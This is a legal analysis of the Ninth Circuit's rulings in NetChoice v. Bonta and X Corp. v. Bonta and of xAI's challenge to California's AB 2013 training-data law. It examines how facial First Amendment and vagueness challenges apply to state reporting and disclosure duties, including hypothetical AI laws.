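NetChoice sued in December 2022. Beth Labson Freeman, a federal trial judge in San Jose, blocked the entire Act in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* in September 2023, more than nine months before it was due to take effect. California had argued that the reports only made businesses think about design features, such as nudges that keep a child online, and had nothing to do with speech. Freeman answered that a company must "express its ideas and analysis about likely harm" to assess how its business model might harm children.

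She could not tell whether the Act regulated only commercial speech, so she assumed in California's favor that Central Hudson review applied. The reporting duty failed even that test, because she did not think it would do much good. California's expert had blamed the design of digital products for harming children. One of the expert's examples was Snapchat's speed filter, which the company dropped only after people had connected it with reckless driving by teenagers. But the Act required businesses to assess the risks of their data management rather than of their designs. They also had to write a plan for reducing those risks, but the Act did not require them to follow it.

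Freeman also ruled against every other provision NetChoice had challenged, and she blocked the rest of the Act because she thought it could not be severed from them. She did not compare the Act's constitutional applications with its unconstitutional ones. Both sides had accepted that NetChoice could argue about the effect on businesses outside its membership, and she found it unnecessary to decide the overbreadth argument. While California's appeal was pending, Moody required courts to make that comparison.

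### Why one answer covered every business

On August 16, 2024, in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit upheld the injunction against the report duty and vacated most of the rest of the injunction. Judge Smith acknowledged that nobody in the case had paid much attention to the facial standard. He thought this did not matter for the report duty, because it "in every application to a covered business, raises the same First Amendment issues."

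California argued that a company could assess the risk of exposing children to harmful material without giving an opinion on which material is harmful. Smith tested this with the state's own example of a student who researches eating disorders for a school project and then, because of data profiling, sees more material about them. He reasoned that the company cannot say whether this is a risk until it decides which material about eating disorders harms children, and cannot plan to reduce the risk until it knows what to block. A game studio and a video site would both have to form such opinions and include them in their reports.

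The phrase "to the extent applicable" gave California a better argument. A business whose product created no such risk could skip the question, so perhaps the duty was harmless for many businesses. Smith replied that a business would first have to find out whether the risk existed, so even the shortest report would require the step that NetChoice objected to.

The challenge to the duty satisfied Moody without a survey of the duty's applications. If a duty is unconstitutional for the same reason every time it applies, there are no valid applications to weigh against the invalid ones, and their number doesn't matter. Whether the duty covers fifty businesses or fifty thousand, the fraction of applications that are unconstitutional, in Alito's terms, is one. It also made no difference that Smith quoted the stricter of Moody's two formulas.

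NetChoice still had to show that the duty was probably unconstitutional. Smith applied strict scrutiny, a harder test than Freeman's, because the duty made businesses give opinions on controversial subjects. It also made them act as censors for the state, since a plan to protect children from harmful content means hiding or removing speech. The confidentiality of the reports did not change his conclusion, because the charity donor case had also concerned information that went only to the government.

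The duty then failed for lack of narrow tailoring. Smith relied on a brief in which the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, pointed out that a lot of online material might distress a child, including mental health forums, news about school shootings, and teenagers' own posts about a death in the family. California could instead have encouraged companies to offer voluntary filters, taught parents to use them, or enforced its existing criminal laws. These reasons apply whichever business is writing the report, so Smith could rule for all the businesses together.

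In a footnote, Smith left open whether a shorter report would be valid if it covered only features that prolong use and the collection of sensitive information. Part of the reporting requirement may therefore have been lawful. The panel blocked all of it because most of the questions concerned content. The panel thus treated each business's report as a single application of the law and did not count the questions separately. If the legislature had put the two questions about data and design in a separate report, NetChoice would have needed a separate argument against it.

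### Why the other provisions went back

Commentators disagreed about how much of the Act was left. Goldman (2024), in *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code*, thought the ruling had gutted key parts of the Act because many other provisions were tied to the impact assessment. EPIC, which had filed a brief supporting the Act, stressed in *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Portion of California AADC* (2024) that the rest was intact for now.

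Most of the provisions the panel returned to Freeman do not clearly regulate speech. For example, the Act bans certain uses of "dark patterns," which California law defines as interfaces that substantially impair a user's ability to choose. Researchers who filed a brief in the case suggested that these might include infinite scrolling on X, autoplay on YouTube and TikTok, and streaks on Snapchat. Smith could not tell from the record whether such features are speech. Even where a ban affected a social media company's editorial choices, it might be a neutral rule subject to a more lenient test than strict scrutiny. Freeman had focused mainly on the effect on social media companies, which are only some of the businesses the Act covers. Smith considered this the same mistake the lower courts had made in Moody.

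The panel also sent back to the district court a provision requiring businesses to present their privacy information, terms of service and community standards prominently and in language suited to the children likely to use the service. Smith agreed that this duty compels speech, and so raises a First Amendment question, in every case. But much of what businesses would have to say is probably factual and uncontroversial, so it would get the lenient Zauderer review. He could not say on the existing record that a substantial majority of the provision's applications would fail First Amendment review.

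That part of the opinion limits how far a developer can rely on the case. The developer must show both that a law makes every covered company speak and that the required speech is unconstitutional for a reason that holds across the industry.

### The social media report

The second appeal concerned AB 587, a 2022 California law that requires social media companies with annual revenue of at least $100 million to post their terms of service and send the Attorney General a report twice a year. Part of the report dealt with six categories of content that the state had chosen: racist or hateful speech, extremist material, misinformation, harassment, foreign political interference, and drug distribution. Each violation could cost a company up to $15,000 a day.

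X Corp. sued on its own. The trial judge refused an injunction in December 2023, reasoning under *Zauderer* that companies had to report only policies they already had. The Ninth Circuit reversed in *X Corp. v. Bonta* on September 4, 2024. Smith again noted that the parties had neglected the facial standard, and again found a facial challenge possible because the report on the six categories raised the same issues for every covered company. X Corp. therefore won a ruling on the law's validity for its competitors as well, without any evidence about how they moderate posts.

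AB 587 did not require a company to adopt a definition of hate speech, and a company without one could say so. Smith thought that answer would still reveal the company's position on a contentious question, just as a definition would. Some users would object to a broad or narrow definition, and others would accuse a company that declined to define the term of moderating too little. He concluded that one could see the problem "from the face of the law," with no need to imagine particular cases.

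Three parts of the report fell for every covered company:

- the statement of whether the terms of service define each of the six categories, with any definitions
- the description of existing policies on those categories
- the statistics on posts that the company had flagged under them, including how many it removed and how often people had viewed them

The rest of the report covered the current text of the terms, any changes since the last report, and how the company enforces the terms, including its use of automated systems and its response to user complaints. The panel did not decide whether those parts are valid, since neither side had addressed what should happen to them. It also did not rule on the separate duty to post terms of service publicly, because X had not appealed that issue.

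Smith said that a platform's existing terms and moderation policies may be commercial speech, but that its opinions about those policies and its reasons for them are a different kind of speech. A law is therefore more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge if it requires a company to publish a document it already has than if it requires the company to restate that document under headings the state has chosen. Goldman (2024) believes, however, that the posting duty also has serious constitutional defects (*Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*).

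### A test and two invented duties

The two rulings suggest that a reporting duty fails on its face when the defect is in what it orders everyone to say, regardless of who is speaking. If whether the duty is lawful depends on which company is speaking, the challenger needs either the full record that Moody describes or an as-applied claim.

Suppose a state regulates three hundred companies that offer chatbots to the public. One provision requires each company to publish how many complaints it received last year, and another requires it to publish its opinion of how likely its chatbot is to expose teenagers to harmful ideas.

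The opinion requirement would probably be invalid for all three hundred companies. Each would have to decide which ideas are harmful, as under the Design Code, even if it then found no risk. The company's size and its chatbot's purpose would not matter.

The complaint count would probably survive a facial challenge. It compels every covered company to speak, but what the company must disclose is a fact about its own business. In the August opinion, Smith contrasted the impact assessment with a California privacy rule that requires businesses handling the data of ten million or more consumers to disclose how many requests they receive to delete or correct it. An outside group had warned that striking down the impact assessment would endanger similar requirements across the country. Smith disagreed, calling the duty to count requests "a far cry" from the impact assessment. A small company with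 no system for logging complaints might still argue that the count was unduly burdensome, but that argument depends on the company's own circumstances and would fit an as-applied challenge.

A real case a year later, *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), supports the same conclusion. The Ninth Circuit ruled for Oregon on a law that requires drug manufacturers to report information about certain prescription drugs. According to the case page of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which had opposed the law, the judges treated the reports as commercial speech and found that the internal pricing disclosures survived intermediate scrutiny.

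A reporting duty can be blocked even when it requires numbers rather than opinions. AB 587's statistics requirement was blocked along with its definitions requirement because a company would have had to sort posts into the state's contested categories to produce the statistics. The invented law would start to resemble AB 587 if it required companies to report complaints about "extremist" answers.

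Requiring opinions can be acceptable too. If the law instead required each company to estimate how likely its chatbot is to leak customers' bank details, a court could probably still decide the question for all three hundred companies at once, but it might well decide in favor of the state. Smith wrote that a duty to measure and disclose certain types of risk to the government "might not create a problem," and that the trouble with the Design Code was that it singled out the risk of children seeing disfavored speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold accordingly advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments and to avoid making businesses adopt the government's framing of a contested issue. The advice is sensible, but a safety report can hardly avoid judgment altogether, and Smith's remark is too tentative to establish how much judgment a state may require.

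### How alike are the companies?

The same instructions can affect companies very differently. A fitness app with no user posts might answer the Design Code's eight questions in an afternoon and find almost nothing to report. A video site would have to characterize an enormous amount of other people's speech and plan what to do about it. Smith answers that both must ask the same threshold question, which shows that both have to think about harmful content but not that they suffer the same injury. A one-line statement that an exercise timer contains nothing harmful is hardly an opinion on a controversial subject. The state's interest may also vary, since it has more reason to demand a report from a service where strangers can message children.

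In August, the panel did not weigh these differences, an omission that is harder to defend because the Act covers so many kinds of business. In its March 2026 ruling in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, the same panel relied on that variety to reject a facial challenge to the Act's definition of a covered business, but maintained that the report duty was different. The objection is much weaker for AB 587, because every company covered by that law is a large platform that hosts users' posts and had to take a position on the same six categories.

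The Harvard Law Review's comment on *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* makes a broader complaint about the 2025 ruling in the Feeds case, where a different panel used similar reasoning to block a rule about hiding "likes" from minors. According to the comment, the Ninth Circuit has created two tracks for facial challenges. A challenger wins without a detailed record if the judges can easily picture what a provision does, but otherwise must produce a record that may be impossible to assemble. The comment calls this little more than "judicial guesswork," because judges may be picturing one familiar product and assuming that others resemble it. It also warns that legislators could protect a bad law by drafting it more vaguely.

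The criticism is fair, but it applies more to product features than to reports. A word like "feedback" can describe different features on many websites, and a judge who thinks only of Instagram will miss some of them. A reporting statute usually lists what the company has to write, so the judge has fewer possible applications to imagine.

Moody is harder to reconcile with the two rulings. Kagan had wanted courts to examine the duty to explain moderation decisions service by service, and Smith examined neither reporting duty that way. The most likely explanation is the level of scrutiny. Kagan was assuming that Zauderer applied, and under Zauderer a court has to ask how heavy the burden is, which often depends on the company. Smith applied strict scrutiny, under which the state has to justify the requirement itself, and the law can fail for every company because a narrower one would have worked.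 A developer that persuades a court to apply strict scrutiny to a reporting duty therefore makes the law harder for the state to defend and a facial ruling much easier to win.

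## 2025 to March 2026: the Design Code case after remand

In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit left the Design Code's report requirement blocked but sent most of the rest of the Act back to Judge Freeman because there wasn't enough evidence about how it applied. On remand, NetChoice argued that every provision was unconstitutional for the same reason, rather than building its case around that evidence. The argument succeeded for a year.

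### One definition for the whole Act

The Act applies only to businesses whose online services are "likely to be accessed by children." NetChoice's amended complaint argued that this coverage definition is content-based, meaning that it singles out speech by its topic or message. Content-based laws normally face strict scrutiny. According to NetChoice, a business cannot tell whether children are likely to use its service without looking at what it publishes, and every provision of the Act depends on the definition. The defect would therefore affect the entire Act, including rules that hardly seem to concern speech, such as the duty to give children an obvious signal when someone is tracking their location.

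The complaint also added an as-applied version of each of NetChoice's six claims. Justice Barrett had recommended as-applied claims in *Moody*, but NetChoice addressed them in one sentence of its motion for an injunction, arguing that the provisions were invalid as applied to its members for the same reasons they were invalid on their face. In her March 2025 order in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Freeman found this argument inadequate, even though California had not replied to it. NetChoice had not said whether any member planned to break the law or whether the state had threatened to enforce it.

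### Why Judge Freeman blocked the Act again

Freeman accepted the coverage theory and blocked the entire Act. She found that the vast majority of services children are likely to use involve expression. NetChoice's examples included film articles on IMDb, book recommendations on Goodreads and podcasts on Techdirt. California's own expert had discussed video games and streaming. California had not identified any application of the Act that did not involve speech.

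The state argued that the definition was content-neutral even if applying it meant looking at content. It relied on City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising (2022), in which the Supreme Court held that a city code imposing extra rules on signs advertising something located elsewhere was content-neutral. An official had to read a sign to apply the code, but the Court reasoned that the message mattered only for working out location. Freeman thought the Design Code was different because its definition mentions games, cartoons, music and celebrities who appeal to children, which she regarded as subject matter.

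Freeman then applied strict scrutiny to all the provisions together. California had argued only that this test did not apply, and had not tried to show that the Act could pass it. The two sides' experts disagreed about whether being online harms children, so in her view the state had not proved that the Act would help. The state also had not explained why enforcing existing laws would not be enough. Since the definition applies whenever the Act does, she concluded that the Act had no constitutional applications to weigh against the unconstitutional ones.

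California objected that Moody requires a challenger to prove its case provision by provision. Freeman answered that Moody had not involved a coverage definition. Her reasoning skips a step, because although most websites publish something, a rule about tracking a child's location may not burden what they publish. The day after the order, Iorio (2025) objected in *Judge in California Age-Appropriate Design Code Case Gets the First Amendment Wrong* that it cast doubt on every law giving children special protection online, including the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. The objection is hard to answer, because one part of the Design Code's definition borrows the federal act's test of whether a service is "directed to children."

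### A facial claim against part of a provision

Freeman also ruled on seven provisions individually, in case the Ninth Circuit disagreed with her about the definition. NetChoice challenged only certain applications of six of them, which California argued a facial challenger could not do.

Freeman disagreed because of Doe v. Reed (2010), another disclosure case. The people behind a Washington petition for a referendum on benefits for same-sex couples wanted to stop the state from releasing referendum petitions under its public records law. The Supreme Court treated their claim as facial because it covered every referendum petition, though not every public record. They lost because releasing a typical petition, such as one about taxes or budgets, imposes only modest burdens. Freeman concluded that a challenger may attack a provision on its face for one class of uses if that class is clear.

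That approach worked against a rule requiring businesses to enforce their own published policies. NetChoice limited its claim to content policies and community standards, and Freeman could see that the state would be second-guessing a company's editorial judgment whenever the state enforced them. The approach failed against limits on using children's data. NetChoice challenged those limits where they affected the use of personal information "to publish content," but Freeman could not tell whether that phrase meant users' posts, a company's own articles or the layout of a page. She thought an injunction in those words would probably be unenforceable.

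In January 2025, in Arizona Attorneys for Criminal Justice v. Mayes, the Ninth Circuit ruled against challengers who asked for more than their argument supported. Arizona required criminal defense teams to contact crime victims through the prosecutor's office. The challengers asked the court to strike down the whole rule, but they objected only to its effect on sharing information with victims and did not contest its main use, which was requests for interviews. An AI developer could avoid this problem by challenging a reporting duty only as it applies to a particular class of models, such as unreleased ones. It would then need evidence about that class alone. California did not appeal Freeman's ruling on the policy rule, so the Ninth Circuit did not review her use of Doe.

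### The denominator in the Feeds case

While California's appeal was pending, a different Ninth Circuit panel explained how much a facial challenger has to prove in the Feeds case, *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (September 2025). SB 976, the law in that case, bars covered services from showing minors personalized feeds of user-shared media without a parent's consent. Judge Ryan Nelson wrote that a facial challenge is "not merely an as-applied challenge extended to cover non-parties" and that it requires different evidence.

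Nelson used the same fraction as Alito had in Moody, and took the word "denominator," for the full set of a law's applications, from a 2003 opinion by Justice Souter. NetChoice had named six platforms it thought SB 976 covered: YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, Nextdoor, Pinterest and X. If it had proved the law unconstitutional for all six, it would have a strong case if the law covered eight services, but six out of two thousand would be almost nothing. Nelson could not tell which number was closer to the truth. He wondered whether the law reached ESPN, the Wall Street Journal, Neopets, chess.com or Airbnb, and guessed that thousands of other platforms might raise the same question.

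In addition to a complete list, NetChoice had to show how other companies' services work, because the constitutional answer depends on it. Nelson, like Barrett in Moody, doubted that a feed is speech if it only responds to what users click on. If the challenger argues that the law is badly tailored, the court also needs the facts supporting that argument for every application. Any application the challenger doesn't contest counts as constitutional. Nelson conceded that current doctrine "may make such a showing unrealistic."

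He did not explain how a trade group would learn a competitor's ranking method, which is probably secret. A developer suing over an AI reporting law would have the same difficulty learning what is in its rivals' internal risk assessments. The developer might persuade a few rivals to join the suit, but NetChoice could hardly persuade thousands of websites to join its own.

The panel did not apply these demands to two default settings that work the same way on every covered service. One hides the number of likes on a post, and the other keeps strangers from seeing a minor's posts. Nelson found the rule on likes content-based and blocked it for everyone. He upheld the privacy setting because it applies regardless of what anyone says and passes a more lenient test.

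The Harvard Law Review's comment on *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* finds a weakness in the ruling on likes. Nelson relied on the 2024 Design Code opinion's suggestion that California could encourage voluntary filters, but the comment points out that the setting that hides likes is much like a voluntary filter, since a parent can turn it off.

SB 976, the law challenged in the Feeds case, also requires companies to report each year how many minors use their services and how many of those minors' parents have opted out of the restrictions. In December 2024, trial judge Edward Davila blocked that requirement on its face as compelled speech, and California did not appeal. The report contains only numbers, not opinions, so his order is some evidence that even a requirement to report bare counts can be vulnerable. But it is only one trial judge's preliminary ruling, and the Ninth Circuit never considered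 it.

### Why the coverage theory failed on appeal

On March 12, 2026, the panel that had decided the first Design Code appeal rejected the coverage theory. Judge Smith again wrote the opinion in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, and he based it on the Act's six indicators of whether children are likely to use a service:

- the service is directed to children, as the federal children's privacy act defines that phrase
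- reliable evidence about the audience shows that a significant number of children routinely use it
- it carries advertisements marketed to children
- it is substantially similar to a service that meets the audience test
- it has design elements known to interest children, such as games or cartoons
- the company's own research shows that children are a significant part of the audience

Smith concluded that any one of the six indicators is enough. If a business had to meet all of them, the indicator about similar services would be pointless, and a company whose own research showed many child users could avoid the law by disputing outside data. NetChoice read the list the same way.

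The theory failed under this reading because the two indicators about audience require only data about who uses the service, which many businesses already have. The indicators about advertisements and design may require a business to look at what it publishes, but a business with many young users is covered whatever it publishes, if anything. California gave examples of services that children are capable of using: Lyft and Waymo rides, StubHub and Ticketmaster tickets, PayPal and Venmo payments, Peloton workouts and Wolfram's Mathematica software. Applying the Act to a payment app because teenagers use it does not obviously raise the same First Amendment issue as applying it to a cartoon site.

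NetChoice replied that the Act's test is whether children are likely to use a service, so whether they are able to use it is irrelevant. That was a fair point, and Smith acknowledged that significant numbers of children might not use the services California had named. But Freeman had made no findings on that question, and NetChoice had the burden of proof. It did not matter that California had given Freeman no examples of its own.

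Under Hansen, a challenger's examples of unconstitutional applications must be "realistic, not fanciful." The panel was generous to the state in letting California's examples help defeat an injunction although nobody had shown that they were realistic. A company suing over an AI law should therefore expect the state to suggest harmless applications late in the case and gather evidence about the likely ones early.

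Smith left open whether some of the definition's indicators target expression, and he did not hold that the definition is content-neutral. He told Freeman to weigh the applications again. NetChoice could still win on the theory by showing that the content-based applications substantially outweigh the others.

NetChoice also argued that the definition raises the same issue for every covered business because it subjects each one to the rest of the Act. Smith answered in a footnote that this is an objection to the rest of the Act rather than to the definition. He required NetChoice to meet the facial standard separately for each provision it challenged. Likewise, a developer that defeats one duty in an AI law will have to meet that standard again for any other duty it challenges on its face. It will also have trouble using NetChoice's theory, because frontier AI laws identify the companies they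 cover by computing power and revenue, neither of which depends on what a company says.

### Coverage definitions in social media laws

NetChoice had cited decisions by federal trial judges who accepted similar theories, and Smith listed seven, concerning laws in Arkansas, Georgia, Mississippi, Ohio, Texas and Utah. He distinguished them because all of those laws targeted social media and defined the services they covered by the kind of speech those services carried. Utah's law, for example, covered sites where people interact socially but not sites for news, sports or shopping. Ohio's exempted product reviews and "widely recognized" news outlets. Only one of these judges had considered a definition based on the age of the audience. That judge had held, in an earlier ruling in the Ohio case, that the definition was not content-based.

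Even the judges who accepted the theory disagreed about what followed from it. The Utah judge treated the entire law as suspect and found no constitutional application. The Texas judge agreed that the definition was content-based but examined each provision separately because he thought Moody required it. The Ninth Circuit has now taken the Texas approach to proof.

Two of these victories have since been lost, at least in part, on appeal. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, ruled for the state in June 2026, according to Masnick and Gellis in *netchoice*. In July, the Fifth Circuit left one injunction against the Texas law in place and vacated another. Mealey's *Split 5th Circuit Affirms One Injunction, Vacates Another In Social Media Law* (2026) reports that the surviving injunction rests on Section 230, a federal statute that protects websites from liability for what their users post.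 That ground does not involve the First Amendment or the coverage definition.

In NetChoice v. Fitch, the trial judge first blocked Mississippi's age verification law on the day the Supreme Court decided Moody, partly because he considered the law's coverage definition content-based. The Fifth Circuit vacated the whole injunction in April 2025 and sent the case back. Higginbotham (2025) wrote for the panel that Moody had "reframed the analysis for facial challenges." Broadband Breakfast's *Mississippi Online Age Verification Law Sent Back to Lower Court for Review* notes that another federal judge had permanently struck down Ohio's law the day before the Fifth Circuit ruled.

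In its second ruling, the Southern District of Mississippi took account of Moody and the Fifth Circuit's opinion and again found the law unconstitutional. But a stay suspended the relief, and in August 2025 the Supreme Court refused to lift the stay. Kavanaugh (2025), in *NetChoice v. Fitch*, agreed with the refusal because NetChoice had not sufficiently shown that the balance of harms favored it. Companies usually treat that factor as a formality in speech cases, and California barely contested it in the Design Code case. A developer seeking an injunction against an AI law would be wise to submit evidence of the harm it expects to suffer during the case.

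### Why age estimation went back

The Design Code requires businesses to estimate the ages of their young users, with greater certainty where their data practices are riskier. Businesses can instead give every user the privacy protections meant for children. Freeman had blocked this provision on its face because she thought it would force every business either to collect private information or to limit what adults could see.

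Smith did not accept either assumption. The provision does not mention restricting content. The protections a business must extend to everyone concern privacy and data, and NetChoice had not challenged half of them. California had also produced evidence of ways to estimate age without collecting anything new, which Freeman had not addressed. NetChoice cited Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton (2025), in which the Supreme Court recognized that age checks on pornographic websites incidentally burden adults. Smith answered that the law in that case required people to prove their age before seeing the material, whereas the Design Code does not.

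Smith did see one way for NetChoice to win. The level of certainty required in age estimates depends on the risks from a business's "data management practices." The blocked report duty used the same phrase and tied it to questions about harmful content. If the phrase has that meaning here, a business might have to judge content before it could decide how carefully to estimate anyone's age. But this provision does not refer to the report duty, and neither side had developed the argument. Smith sent the question back to Freeman, who also had to find out how the provision works at different businesses. Under Hansen, the court had to determine what the provision meant before it could count its unconstitutional applications.

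### Vagueness as a separate facial route

NetChoice did keep five provisions blocked, and did so without tallying their constitutional and unconstitutional applications. Four limit what businesses may do with children's data. One of these bans any use that a business knows, or has reason to know, is "materially detrimental" to a child's health or well-being. The other three restrict profiling children, collecting unnecessary information and using information for new purposes, with exceptions that depend on "the best interests of children." Among other things, the fifth bans dark patterns that lead children to do something materially detrimental to themselves.

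Freeman had rejected the First Amendment challenge to all five because NetChoice could not define the applications it was attacking. But the same uncertainty about what they covered supported NetChoice's vagueness claim. She found all five unconstitutionally vague, and the Ninth Circuit agreed. A law is too vague under the due process clause if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids or if its wording invites arbitrary enforcement, and courts apply this rule more strictly when speech is involved.

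California offered clear examples of detriment, such as using a child's information to connect the child with an abuser or to recommend tobacco. If the court had been counting applications, those would have counted as constitutional. Smith called them extreme cases and asked about sleep loss, distraction and hurt feelings, on which the Act gives no guidance. The Act also refers to the well-being of "a child," so a company with millions of young users could be liable for one child's reaction. The state suggested reading the detriment standard to mean meaningful harm to a child's physical state, mental state or overall health and happiness. A narrow reading had saved the federal statute in Hansen, but California's proposed reading was about as open-ended as the Act's own wording.

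Smith also rejected the state's other defenses. California argued that "best interests" was a familiar standard from custody cases. Smith replied that a family court applies it to one child after hearing the facts, while a business would have to apply it in advance to every child who might use its service. He also thought the requirement that a business have "reason to know" of the harm did not help, because the business still could not tell what counts as harm.

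In the Feeds case, Nelson had rejected a vagueness claim against the term "addictive feed." SB 976 defines the term by whether a service uses information about the user to choose what to show, and the definition does not depend on the word "addictive." Some feeds would be hard to classify, but Nelson did not think this made the term vague, because a company knows what to look for. Freeman similarly rejected a vagueness claim against age estimation because the task was clear, even though the required precision was uncertain.

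Suppose an AI law required developers to report "any model behavior materially detrimental to the public." A company would not know whether that included rude answers, bad investment advice or lost jobs, and the Design Code ruling would strongly support a vagueness claim. Such a claim would probably fail if the law instead required a report whenever someone stole a model's underlying files. The company might have trouble establishing whether a theft had happened, but it would know what it had to report.

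This route helps a challenger because it depends mostly on the wording of the statute. Smith did not mention Moody in this part of his opinion or ask for evidence about other companies. However, a legislature can respond by adding a definition. NetChoice's victory on the data limits would not stop California from banning specific harmful uses of children's information. It also did not establish that the limits violate freedom of speech.

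Freeman had also found the policy enforcement rule vague. NetChoice pointed to Reddit's ban on attacking "marginalized or vulnerable groups" and the New York Times's request for "respectful language" in comments. A company may understand its own rules but be unable to predict how a state official will read them. An AI law that punished developers for departing from their own published safety frameworks could raise the same concern, particularly if the frameworks were loosely worded. The March 2026 opinion leaves the rule's status unclear. Smith said the rule was not part of the appeal, but his conclusion vacates the injunction except as to the limits on data use and dark patterns.

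### After the March 2026 ruling

Both sides welcomed parts of the decision, and they disagree mostly about which parts to count. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026) describes the opinion as a third rebuke of NetChoice's litigation tactics. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Guts California's Kids Code Once Again* (2026) regards most of the law as effectively unconstitutional and blames the Supreme Court for the procedural mess. By NetChoice's count, five of the six substantive provisions it challenged remain blocked. Those provisions will matter more to a business deciding how to comply, and Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) stresses that they include several of the most consequential ones. But the next challenger will have to deal with the ruling on the coverage theory, which the state clearly won.

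The case went back to Freeman with three issues unresolved, which were the coverage definition, age estimation, and whether the Act can operate without its 90-day period for fixing violations. Holland & Knight (2026) wrote in March that nobody yet knew whether NetChoice would renew its challenge. The firm added that the Act might remain unenforceable for a while, since California had agreed to pause enforcement the last time. As of July 2026, NetChoice's timeline of the case listed nothing after the March ruling.

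In August 2026, a California judge again refused to block the Feeds law, reasoning that a personalized feed for minors is a "mirror" of the user's own interests and therefore not the platform's speech (Stanciuc 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*).

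## December 2025 to November 2026: companies sue over a law's effect on themselves

NetChoice could not get as-applied relief in the Feeds case because it was a trade association. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) recounts the Ninth Circuit's reasoning that a judge would have to examine how each member's algorithm chooses posts, which required the members themselves to take part. Meta and Google's YouTube, both NetChoice members, then sued California in their own names, as did TikTok, which is not a member. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued alone over California's training-data law, AB 2013. All four based their claims on their own products, and none got a preliminary injunction from the trial court.

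### What AB 2013 requires

AB 2013 covers generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Since January 1, 2026, a developer must post a "high-level summary" of its training data on its own website before offering such a system to Californians. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) goes through the statute's twelve topics. They include the datasets' owners or sources, the kinds and amount of data, and the data's purpose in the system. A developer must also disclose whether it bought or licensed the data, whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material, when it was collected, and whether any of it is synthetic.

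The law covers systems released since January 1, 2022, including free ones, and has no size threshold. It treats as a developer anyone who builds a system for public use or substantially modifies one, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data). It therefore covers companies ranging from OpenAI to a two-person company that adapts someone else's model. The only exemptions are for systems used solely for security and integrity, systems that operate aircraft, and defense systems available only to a federal entity.

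AB 2013 has no penalties of its own. A legislative committee expected the state to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, and the state's Justice Department has asked for money to do that. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, noted in January that the statute does not specify how detailed a training-data summary must be and that the Attorney General had issued no guidance. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted summaries. OpenAI's, according to Popular AI, lists broad sources such as public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. xAI has posted a summary in similarly broad terms.

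### What xAI asked for

xAI filed its complaint on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect, and moved for an injunction on January 16, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company attacked AB 2013 under the First Amendment and the Takings Clause only as applied to itself. It argued that the law was unconstitutionally vague both on its face and as applied.

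The Takings Clause forbids the government to take private property without paying for it, and trade secrets can count as property. xAI argued that a model gains an edge from data its rivals lack, so a public summary would give those rivals a "roadmap". It said consumers would gain little, because they care about how a model performs, not about the technical details of its datasets. Under the First Amendment, xAI argued that strict scrutiny should apply because AB 2013 dictates the content of its speech and favors a viewpoint. It added that the law would fail any test because it was so poorly suited to informing consumers.

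X Corp. had won a facial ruling against AB 587 in 2024 without any evidence about its competitors. xAI, which owns and operates the social network X according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*, did not seek a similar ruling against AB 2013, probably because the two laws require different kinds of disclosure. AB 587 made every large platform take a position on hate speech and extremism. AB 2013 mostly requires facts about a product, and the harm from disclosing them depends on the company. Disclosure may do considerable harm to a company with an unusual dataset, but almost none to one that fine-tuned a public model on Wikipedia. AB 2013 covers many companies of the second kind, and they would count in the state's favor in a facial suit.

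xAI asked for relief that was broader than its claims. The first page of its motion describes an action "seeking statewide relief," and xAI asked the judge to stop California from enforcing AB 2013, without limiting the request to enforcement against xAI. To get relief that broad, xAI would have had to meet the facial standard.

### Judge Bernal's order

Judge Jesus Bernal of the Central District of California denied the injunction on March 4, 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of his reasoning. Bernal first considered whether the summaries are commercial speech. They do not propose a sale, but the Ninth Circuit has allowed states to require information for people who are in, or might enter, a commercial transaction. Bernal thought AB 2013 fit that description because it helps people compare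 AI models. Before relying on a model, for example, a consumer might want to know whether it was trained on certain medical data.

xAI contended that California's real aim was political. It quoted a statement that the law would help identify "data riddled with implicit and explicit biases," and argued that the state was trying to change what Grok says by targeting the data behind it. Bernal traced the statement to the California Labor Federation, which had supported the bill, and found nothing like it in the statute. He accepted that some people might choose a model for its politics, but thought they were entitled to. X Corp. had been in a stronger position because AB 587 listed the contested categories in its text.

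Bernal then chose between the two tests for commercial speech, Zauderer and Central Hudson. He was inclined to think the summaries were factual and uncontroversial, which would have satisfied Zauderer. But the Supreme Court has made little use of Zauderer outside rules on misleading advertising, so he applied Central Hudson. Sokhansanj and Arnold observe that this test is stricter than the review courts have traditionally given disclosure rules.

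Even so, Bernal denied xAI an injunction. He wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use information about training data. He acknowledged that consumer curiosity alone is generally not a substantial state interest, and that evidence might later show that the summaries were of limited use or that the law demanded more than it needed to. He found that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits," but not the likelihood of success that an injunction requires.

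Bernal accepted that AB 2013 compels commercial speech and was unsure whether California could justify it, yet he counted that uncertainty against xAI. This is the most questionable part of the order, because Central Hudson puts the burden on the state. Under a Ninth Circuit rule for the injunction stage, a company need only make a colorable claim that a law infringes its speech, and the government must then justify the law. The August 2026 order in the SB 976 cases also quotes this rule. xAI challenges Bernal's handling of the burden in its opening brief on appeal. According to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), xAI argued that consumer curiosity was the only interest California had asserted, and that Bernal had relied on speculation about what the state might someday prove.

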